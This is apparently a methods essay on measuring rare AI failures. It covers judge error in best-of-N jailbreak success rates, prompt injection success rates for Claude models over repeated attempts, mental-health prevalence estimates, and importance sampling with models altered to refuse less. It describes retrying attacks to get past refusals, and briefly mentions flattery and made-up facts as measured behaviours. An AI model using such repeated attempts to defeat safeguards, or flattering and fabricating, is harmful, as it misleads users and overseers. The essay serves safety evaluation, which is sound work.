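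Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would, over 50 independent attempts, report success on 39.5% of requests even if no answer was harmful. At 10,000 attempts, a false positive rate of one in 50,000 would produce false successes on 18% of requests, which could account for all of Olmo-3-7B's figure. By the rule of three, ruling out a false positive rate that low would take about 150,000 harmless answers with no false flags.

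Reading the flagged answers would take much less work. Olmo-3-7B had flagged answers to only 56 requests, so a person could start with one answer from each. Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations. The closest thing to a human check is an informal reading by Nguyen and colleagues, who largely agreed with Qwen3-30B on the requests it had counted as successes. Their reading suggests that many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real, but it covers one older model, 50 requests and 100 attempts.

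### Rates that should not be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. A comparison of two rates is meaningful only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately. They find comparisons in jailbreak research that are equivalent to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which no medical trial would do.

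A paper by Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack counted as a success on a request if any of 392 answers succeeded, while the established attack had only one answer per request. With a 1% chance of success per answer, an attack would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the new attack is better.

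Huang and colleagues varied the model's sampling settings and concluded that some settings made it more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero. With enough attempts, even a slight chance is likely to produce at least one success. This also makes it more likely that the jump in Angell and colleagues' table comes mainly from the number of attempts rather than from the switch from greedy to sampled answers.

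One attack can look better than another because it was allowed more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack with a single answer per request and another with up to 25. The first had a success rate of 32% and the second 64%. When they allowed both at most five answers, the first attack's rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. The new limit also reduced the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

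Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single prompt, while others use it for the share of requests on which at least one prompt works. If an attacker has ten prompts, each of which works on a different tenth of the requests, the first rate is 10% and the second is 100%.

They recommend comparing any new attack with repeating the unmodified request. They took 160 unmodified requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2-7B at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

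Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate, and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. A high success rate on such requests may only show that the model answers harmless questions.

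### Equal systems with unequal scores

Two systems with the same true success rate can also receive different scores because the judge makes different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 0.5 for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected measured success rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

These figures are enough to work out the judge's errors. Each system gives 100 answers, 50 of them harmful. On system A, the judge catches 38 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 of the harmless ones, so it flags 46 in total. On system B, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so it flags 60. It makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are missed harmful answers on A and false alarms on B. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal this difference.

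The numbers above are invented, but real judges also disagree about which of two systems is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored an attack on two Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%. At least one judge must rank the two models wrongly, but the rates alone don't show which. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's true and false positive rates separately for each model and attack, and to correct for the judge's errors where those rates differ.

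None of this affects tests that only look for examples. A single harmful answer, confirmed by a person, proves that the model can produce one, whatever the success rate.

### One attempt or many

Some developers now publish success rates for both one attempt and many. The clearest figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model in July, describes large gains in resistance to these attacks. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

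Figures for older models show how much the success rate can grow with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column below shows what the many-attempt rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

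| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the simple formula predicts, by a wide margin at 100 attempts or more, probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy scenarios and keep failing on the hard ones. Evaluators therefore can't infer a many-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate and have to measure both.

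Not every developer reports prompt injection results for more than one number of attempts. VentureBeat compared documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave rates at one, ten and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at one and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

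A many-attempt rate is the right figure for a persistent attacker, who can retry easily and needs to succeed only once. The number of attempts to allow depends on the attacker. Someone with a downloaded model can draw 10,000 answers unobserved, while a developer that hosts its own model can limit or block an account long before that. The attacker also has to recognize the one useful answer among thousands of refusals, which is easy for working code but hard for a chemical recipe.

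The single-attempt rate is more informative for ordinary use, because most people ask once and take the answer they get. As in the medical example, multiplying this rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of harmful answers across all users. This only works if the test requests resemble real ones, and StrongREJECT's do not. The test should use the product's normal sampling settings, since greedy decoding can miss failures that users would sometimes see.

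Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the share of requests that succeed against the number of attempts. Readers could then find the rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker or user to make, and see whether the ranking of two models changes as attempts increase.

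## How many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency: correcting for the judge's errors

Jailbreak testers write the harmful requests themselves, but a company that wants to know how many of its users are in distress has to look for signs of it in conversations that are almost all about something else. The best-known estimates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They describe what users wrote, regardless of how ChatGPT replied.

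| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Under the broader definition, the share of users would probably be higher than 0.15%. One person can also show several kinds of signs and appear in more than one row, so the share of users in at least one row is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

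Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal plans. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. In a footnote, it describes a tradeoff between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real cases) and recall (the true positive rate). It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. OpenAI gives no values for precision or recall and does not say whether it corrected its estimates for false alarms.

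Psychiatrists and psychologists also disagree about these conversations. When they rated more than 1,800 model responses, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI gives no agreement rate for deciding which users are in distress.

News reports in 2026 still relied on these estimates. In May, the Croatian news site tportal's *OpenAI uvodi sustav upozorenja za mentalno zdravlje u ChatGPT-u* described the 0.07% of users as showing signs of episodes connected with AI use, but OpenAI had counted possible signs whatever their cause. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) tests how well models respond, so it can't update the estimates. More than a quarter of its 1,215 synthetic conversations are emergencies, and OpenAI warns that the mix of topics does not match real use, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud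 mental*.

### Subtracting the false alarms

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $\theta$ be the prevalence, $t$ the judge's true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. Real cases contribute $\theta t$ to the share of conversations that the judge flags, and harmless conversations contribute $(1-\theta)f$. The flagged share is therefore

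$$q = \theta t + (1-\theta) f = f + (t-f)\,\theta$$

and solving for the prevalence gives

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

In a hypothetical example, 0.1% of a million conversations are real emergencies, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 emergencies and 4,995 of the 999,000 other conversations. In total, it flags 0.59% of conversations, almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of those flags are correct.

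With the right error rates, the formula recovers the true 0.1%. But if the evaluators believe the false positive rate is 0.4%, which is a tenth of a percentage point too low, they get 0.21%. If they believe it is 0.6%, a tenth of a point too high, they get a negative number, which they would probably report as zero. If they have the false positive rate right but believe the true positive rate is 80%, they get 0.11%.

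The same calculation shows how uncertain OpenAI's 0.07% is. If it is the uncorrected share of users that a judge flagged, the judge's false positive rate can be at most about 0.07%, because a higher rate would produce more false alarms than there were flags. Even within that limit, the estimated number of users who show signs of an emergency varies widely depending on the judge's error rates. The error rates below are invented.

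| True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected share of users | People per week, of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.078% | 620,000 |
| 90% | 0.03% | 0.044% | 360,000 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.011% | 90,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.14% | 1,120,000 |
| 50% | 0.03% | 0.080% | 640,000 |

False alarms also inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. Suppose each user sends about 20 messages a week, one flagged message is enough to count the user, and the judge wrongly flags 0.003% of harmless messages at random. If the judge flags 0.01% of all messages, about 70% of those flags are correct. But the false flags are spread over many people, so about 0.06% of users would get at least one. If the correctly flagged messages all came from 0.01% of users, who each sent many of them, the judge would flag 0.07% of users, and six out of seven of those users would be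 false alarms. OpenAI does not say how many flagged messages it takes to count a user.

### A definition that changes the rate 23-fold

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined why published estimates differ so much. OpenAI had reported emergencies in 0.01% of messages, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI chatbots as companions. McBain and colleagues suspected that such figures measure different things.

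A language model classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It flagged 0.21% of them under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% under a broad one, which required only some mental health content. The 95% intervals are narrow (0.20% to 0.22% and 4.84% to 4.95%) because they cover only sampling error.

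Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that Anthropic and University of Toronto researchers found "reality distortion" in one of every 1,300 conversations with the chatbot Claude, or 0.08%. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but it is a share of conversations, not users. The researchers also counted conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, while OpenAI counted signs of illness.

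To check their classifier, McBain and colleagues had two people label 370 conversations and a third settle the 22 disagreements. Against these labels, the classifier had a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 5%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the broad estimate gives (4.90 − 5)/(87 − 5), which is slightly below zero. Taken literally, this result would mean that none of the 30,394 flagged conversations were related to mental health.

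That can't be right, because people confirmed 67% of the classifier's flags in the sample of 370. The published percentages imply that about 39 of the 370 conversations concerned mental health and that the classifier flagged about 50, or 14%. At a rate of 4.90%, a random sample of the full collection should have produced about 18 flags. Either the sample differed from the full collection or the check used a different rule for what counts as a flag, so the 5% probably does not apply to the broad estimate.

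Even if it did apply, the sample would be too small. About 17 false alarms among 331 harmless conversations are compatible with a false positive rate of 3% to 8%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.3%. Under the strict definition, 370 random conversations would contain fewer than one real case on average.

### Starting from the human labels

In the invented example, to estimate the prevalence to within 0.05 percentage points with the Rogan-Gladen formula, humans would have to label about 95,000 harmless conversations just to measure the false positive rate. If doctors instead labelled 95,000 random conversations, they would find about 95 real emergencies, and counting these would give the prevalence to within 0.02 points without a judge.

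Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar J - \bar j)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the share of the small sample that people identified as real cases, $\bar j$ is the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and $\bar J$ is the share of the large sample that it flagged. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge can move the estimate. If the judge flags a larger share of the small sample than of the large one, the small sample probably has a higher share of real cases too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The judge's false alarms appear in both $\bar J$ and $\bar j$, so they cancel out on average.

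Suppose doctors label 10,000 conversations and find 12 emergencies, or 0.12%. The judge flags 0.65% of the same conversations, including 11 of the 12 emergencies, and 0.59% of another million. The original method adds the difference between the judge's two rates to the doctors' rate with a weight of 1, which gives 0.12 + (0.59 − 0.65), or 0.06%. A later version, PPI++, calculates the weight from how closely the judge's labels follow the doctors', which here gives a weight of about 0.17 and an estimate of 0.11%. The smaller weight is much better in this case because, with a weight of 1, random variation in the judge's false alarms would make the estimate's variance about five times that of an estimate from the doctors' labels alone.

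PPI++ can't do much with a poor judge, however. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give formulas for the variance of several such methods. With large samples, even an unlimited supply of judge labels reduces the variance of the human count by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between human and judge labels:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(t-f)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{q(1-q)}$$

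If half of all outputs are failures and the judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, $\rho^2$ is 64%, which is equivalent to having almost three times as many human labels. In the emergency example, $\rho^2$ is only 14%, equivalent to having 16% more labels. Cutting the judge's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.01% would raise $\rho^2$ to 81%.

The method also needs the doctors to find some real cases. If they label only 1,000 conversations, there is a 37% chance that none of them is an emergency. The calculated weight and the estimate are then both zero, however many conversations the judge has labelled.

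### Limiting how bad the judge can be

Shen and colleagues estimate the prevalence and the judge's two error rates together, instead of adjusting the human count. Using constrained maximum likelihood, they choose the three values that make all the observed human and judge labels most probable. They allow only error rates within limits calculated from the human-labelled sample. Without these limits, a small sample can lead to implausible error rates and a poor estimate of the prevalence.

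By default, the limits are the ends of a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% chance of containing the true value, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. If people label 1,000 harmless conversations and the judge flags five, the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.34% to 0.88%. If the true rate is outside the interval, the estimate will be biased. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from one sample to the next.

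They measured the tradeoff by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate, which increases with both bias and variation. In one experiment, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments, with a larger model as the judge. In another, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. For each dataset, they repeatedly hid most of the human labels, estimated the failure rate from the rest and compared it with the rate in the full data.

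Constrained likelihood had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than PPI++ and similar methods, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe answers. These gains are useful but moderate, because a 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

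These gains may not carry over to rare failures, because 40% to 60% of the outputs in the simulations were failures. Shen and colleagues also show that a small error in the false positive rate causes $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much bias as an equal error in the true positive rate, where $\theta$ is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that is 999 times as much. In the emergency example, limits of 0.34% and 0.88% on the false positive rate would still allow a prevalence anywhere from zero to 0.28%, even if the true positive rate were known exactly. Their theory covers only error rates fixed in advance, where a wrong value causes a bias that more data does not remove. In practice, they calculate limits from the same labels that produce the estimate, which the theory does not cover.

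For rare failures, it is most useful to group conversations by whether the judge flagged them. Suppose doctors label 1,000 random flagged conversations and confirm that 153 are emergencies. Since the judge flags 0.59% of all conversations, emergencies that it flagged make up between about 0.08% and 0.10% of all conversations. This is a reliable lower limit on the prevalence, and it takes about a hundredth of the labels that the Rogan-Gladen correction needed. The doctors still have to estimate how many emergencies the judge missed, which is difficult because only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is an emergency.

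OpenAI may already have some labels of this kind. tportal describes a feature that can alert a ChatGPT user's chosen contact when the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. A small team reviews each automated flag before OpenAI sends an alert. The share of flags that the reviewers confirm would let outsiders roughly estimate the system's precision, at least for self-harm.

### When the raw rate is better

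Correcting the rate with too few labels makes it less accurate. In the emergency example, the raw rate of 0.59% is too high by 0.49 percentage points. If the evaluators measure the false positive rate on fewer than about 260 harmless conversations, the corrected rate will typically be off by more than that.

If the evaluators test the judge on only 100 harmless conversations, they would never get an answer close to the true rate of 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that the judge flags none of the conversations. The evaluators would then take its false positive rate to be zero and adjust the measured rate from 0.59% to 0.66%, further from the truth. If the judge flags even one, they would take its false positive rate to be at least 1%, get a negative corrected rate and report zero.

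Correcting can also be worse than not correcting when the error rates come from a different population, as the WildChat figures show, or from unreliable human labels. Among 1,000 harmless conversations, the judge in the example wrongly flags about five. If the doctors misclassify one of those five, the estimated false positive rate shifts by 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to double the corrected prevalence or turn it negative.

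In these situations, it is better to report the raw rate as the share of conversations that the judge flagged, followed by the range of true rates that plausible judge errors allow. Calculating the upper end does not require the false positive rate. The corrected prevalence is highest when there are no false alarms, so it can't exceed $q/t$, which is 0.59%/0.9, or about 0.66%, in the example. The lower end is zero unless people have confirmed some of the flags. A range from zero to 0.66% is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that there were no emergencies, as a corrected figure of 0% would.

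Raw rates can also be enough to measure change. If the judge's error rates stay the same, subtracting one flagged share from another cancels out the false positive rate. A rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2% then raises the flagged share by 0.09 percentage points, regardless of how much of that share is false alarms. This comparison requires the same judge, the same definitions and similar users. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. As with jailbreak tests, the judge's errors may also differ between models.

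### Describing a detector of rare events

Developers often summarize a judge's quality in a single number, and many of these depend on the prevalence in the test data. F1, one of the most popular, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. The table shows both for the judge in the emergency example, which has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% at every prevalence.

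| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a judge that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.94 | 94.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.93 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 1% | 65% | 0.75 | 99.4% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 0.26 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 99.5% | 99.99% |

As real cases become rarer, the same judge's F1 falls almost to zero while its accuracy rises. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a judge that never flags anything has higher accuracy than this one.

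*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) illustrates the problem with F1. It classifies which conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI test set, concern mental health, and reports an F1 of 0.990 with no false alarms. The published percentages fit a human check in which about half of the conversations concerned mental health. If the check covered 100 conversations, zero false alarms among the 50 on other topics would still allow a false positive rate of almost 6%. Even with a rate of 1%, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct if only 0.1% of conversations were real cases. The classification may be adequate for HealthBench, where 332 of 5,000 conversations concern mental health, but its F1 does not show how well it would detect emergencies among ordinary users.

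These metrics can also lead developers to choose a bad threshold. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that as events become rarer, the threshold that maximizes F1, accuracy or the Matthews correlation coefficient moves toward an extreme, where the detector flags nothing or everything. He proposes a score that does not depend on prevalence,

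$$\frac{t}{\alpha f + (1-\alpha)}$$

where the user sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 according to how much false alarms matter. In his simulations, with events as rare as one in a million, this score kept both the threshold and the ranking of models stable.

A stable threshold is an advantage when missing an event matters more as events become rarer, which Nikolopoulos assumes for uses such as monitoring financial crises. It is less suitable for estimating prevalence, where false alarms become more of a problem as real cases become rarer. The Matthews coefficient, the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, reflects this. For the judge in the table, it falls from 0.92 at a prevalence of 10% to 0.37 at 0.1%. Its square is $\rho^2$, which limits how much a judge can help in prediction-powered inference, so the judge becomes less useful for estimating the rate.

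The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one. It does not depend on prevalence, although Nikolopoulos writes that it approaches 1 as events become rarer. AUC is a poor measure for finding rare events because it averages over every possible false positive rate, including rates of 20% or 50% that are too high to use.

Two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.9 and still differ widely in how many rare cases they catch. Suppose the first scores 80% of real cases above every harmless conversation but can't distinguish the other 20% from harmless ones. The second detector's scores for real and harmless conversations form overlapping bell curves of equal width, with real cases scoring higher on average. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first detector catches 80% of real cases and the second about 10%. If 0.1% of conversations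 are real cases, 44% of the first detector's flags are correct, compared with 9% of the second's.

Reports on a rare-event detector should therefore give its true positive rate at a stated, very low false positive rate. About half of the flags are correct when the false positive rate equals the prevalence multiplied by the true positive rate, so as a rough guide, the stated false positive rate should be no higher than the expected prevalence. If 0.07% of users have emergencies, a true positive rate measured at a 1% false positive rate is of little use, because the detector would wrongly flag almost 10 million of a billion weekly users. If 0.01% of messages involve emergencies, the false positive rate has to be about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 harmless messages without a single flag.

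## Estimating a one-in-10,000 failure by reweighting

When a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 500 contains no failures 95% of the time, so even a perfect judge would usually have none to find. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing answers from an altered model that fails often and weighting the failures. Evaluators choose the altered model when they design the test, and that choice determines which answers they collect. The weighting is post-processing, so anyone with the stored answers and their probabilities can redo it differently.

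### Weighting each failure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer $x$, which is $p(x)$ under the original model and $q(x)$ under the altered one. Evaluators draw $k$ answers from the altered model, and a judge sets $h(x)$ to 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. Each failure gets a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimated failure rate is

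$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The altered model gives a particular failing answer $x$ with probability $q(x)$, and that answer adds $p(x)/q(x)$ to the sum, so its expected contribution is $q(x) \times p(x)/q(x) = p(x)$. Adding these contributions over all failing answers gives the original model's failure rate. This only works if the altered model can give every failing answer that the original can.

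In an invented example, a model fails with probability 0.0001 and its altered version with probability 0.2. If the alteration makes every failing answer 2,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The evaluators draw 500 answers from the altered model and find 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001. The estimate's standard error is about 9% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

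### One answer that doubles the estimate

Real alterations increase the likelihood of some failures more than others. Suppose the sample also includes one failure of an unusual kind, which the alteration makes only 20 times as likely. Its weight is 0.05, equal to the combined weight of the other 100 failures, so it doubles the estimate to 0.0002.

Analysts can limit the influence of such answers by capping the weights. With a cap of 0.005, the unusual failure raises the estimate by only a tenth, to 0.00011. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the altered model produces unusual failures, which a single sample can't show.

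If the altered model produces an unusual failure in one of every 5,000 answers, the true failure rate is 0.00011. Uncapped estimates average to the true rate but have a standard deviation of 0.000033, because most samples contain no unusual failure and a few contain one. The cap lowers the average estimate by 8% and the standard deviation by about 70%, so it is worthwhile here. If the altered model produces an unusual failure in one of every 500 answers, the true rate is 0.0002 and the cap lowers the average estimate to 0.00011. Drawing more answers would reduce the variance of the uncapped estimate but would not remove the bias of the capped one. This bias always makes the model look safer than it is, because a cap can only lower weights.

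Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. In slightly simplified notation, their result is

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{\theta}\right)^2=\frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $r$ is the altered model's failure rate, and $D$ measures how unequal the weights of its failures are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Direct sampling has $r = 0.0001$ and equal weights, so the bracketed term is about 10,000. In the first version of the example, with $r = 0.2$ and equal weights, the term is 4. With one unusual failure in every 500 answers, it is about 125, and unequal weights account for 121 of that. An altered model that fails more often can therefore give a worse estimate if it concentrates on a few kinds of failure.

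The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which gives the number of equally weighted failures that would carry as much information. For 100 failures of equal weight it is 100, and adding the unusual failure reduces it to about 4. Capping that failure's weight at 0.005 raises the effective sample size to about 60 without adding information, so analysts should calculate it before applying a cap.

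A high effective sample size is much less informative than a low one. If one in 500 altered answers is an unusual failure, 37% of samples of 500 contain none. In those samples, the effective sample size is at its maximum, but the estimate is about half the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that no calculation from the observed weights can rule out failures missing from the sample.

The effective sample size can also mislead if it covers all answers rather than only failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested several sampling methods on toxic stories. A deliberately uninformative version had the highest effective sample size, 4,085, but found no failures in 91% of runs. Only about 0.1% of its 14,336 answers were failures, so the effective sample size must include harmless answers.

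### How well the weighted estimates match direct counts

The ideal altered model would give only failing answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single answer would be enough to measure it. Building this model would require already knowing which answers fail and how often, so Angell and colleagues approximate it. They create a range of altered models that refuse harmful requests less often, and run a pilot that samples from each on a tenth of the requests. They then choose the model that assigns the highest probability to the pilot's harmful answers, with more weight on answers the original model is more likely to give. This is a form of the cross-entropy method. Heavier alteration produces more harmful answers but also more unequal weights, so the most heavily altered model is not necessarily the best.

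Angell and colleagues used the chosen model to draw 1,000 answers to each request and compared the weighted estimates with direct counts from 10,000 answers. The estimates mostly matched the counts, and the researchers report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 prompts for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behavior. The reported reduction in samples does not account for the pilot or for calculating each answer's probability under both models.

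Comparing an importance-sampling estimate with a direct sample is least informative for the rare failures that importance sampling is supposed to measure. At a true rate of one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 contains one failure on average. A count of one is compatible with any rate from about 0.00025% to 0.056%, a 220-fold range, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

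Angell and colleagues also exclude requests for which the direct estimate is zero, which removes 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. This makes the agreement look closer by leaving out some overestimates. For example, if 10,000 direct answers contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. A weighted estimate of 1% would then be at least 30 times too high, but it would not be included in the comparison.

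Second, the exclusion can make correct estimates look too low. With a true rate of one in 100,000, a direct sample of 10,000 contains a failure about 10% of the time. Only those samples stay in the comparison, and each gives a direct estimate of at least one in 10,000. A perfect weighted estimate would then appear at least ten times too low.

They also raise any estimate below one in a million to that value. The remaining direct estimates are all at least one in 10,000, so this floor affects only the weighted estimates. If the direct estimate is one in 10,000 and the weighted estimate is zero, their ratio is infinite, but the floor makes it look like a 100-fold error.

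The floor probably exaggerates the errors of smaller direct samples too. Angell and colleagues measure error by the logarithm of the ratio between two estimates, which is undefined when either is zero. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 500 direct answers has no failures 61% of the time. A floor of one in a million turns each of these zeros into a 1,000-fold error. The error would be only tenfold with a floor of one in 10,000. Part of importance sampling's measured advantage therefore depends on where they set the floor.

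A better check would keep the zeros and group requests by their weighted estimates. If 100 requests have weighted estimates of about one in 100,000, their million direct answers should contain about ten failures. A count of zero or 100 would show the estimates were wrong, even though most individual direct estimates would be zero.

### The same request in other words

Weighted estimates need fewer answers, so Angell and colleagues could measure all the paraphrases Grok-3 wrote, 25 for each of 309 requests (it refused to rephrase the other four). Many of the paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

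For a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most harmful wording. For the same request, Phi-4's rose from about one in a million to 19%. The Qwen figures are easier to trust because direct sampling can measure both. Angell and colleagues' lowest published estimate above zero, five in a trillion for another request to Phi-4, is far below anything they could check. The estimate may be that low only because the altered model never produced the failures that matter most.

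The highest of 25 estimates is also likely to be an overestimate. To check for this, Angell and colleagues sampled 200 answers directly for each of the most harmful wordings, and the results were broadly consistent with the weighted estimates. The large increases are therefore probably real, but the exact ratios are unreliable when the starting estimate is tiny.

Because the probability depends on the wording, how to combine results across wordings is another post-processing choice. If Qwen's probability were 45% for one wording and 0.02% for each of the other 25, including the original, the median would be 0.02%, the average 1.75% and the maximum 45%. The average is appropriate if users choose among the wordings at random, and the maximum if an attacker can try them all.

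### Three newer designs

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble, one of three methods from autumn 2026 for finding rare failures, leaves the model unchanged. It starts many answers at once with equal weights that add up to 1. At intervals, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some and drops others so that every group has about the same number. It divides each group's weight equally among its members. If a partial answer with a weight of 0.001 seems relatively likely to end in failure, it might become ten copies with weights of 0.0001, which then continue independently. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure. Copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased however the evaluators form the groups, but poor groups increase its variance.

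*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. Reversing and exaggerating the difference between them gives a series of altered models that fail more and more often. ALE measures the failure rate of one of these models and extrapolates back to the two real ones, assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly with the amount of alteration. It estimates the slope from how quickly the sampled failures become more likely as the alteration increases.

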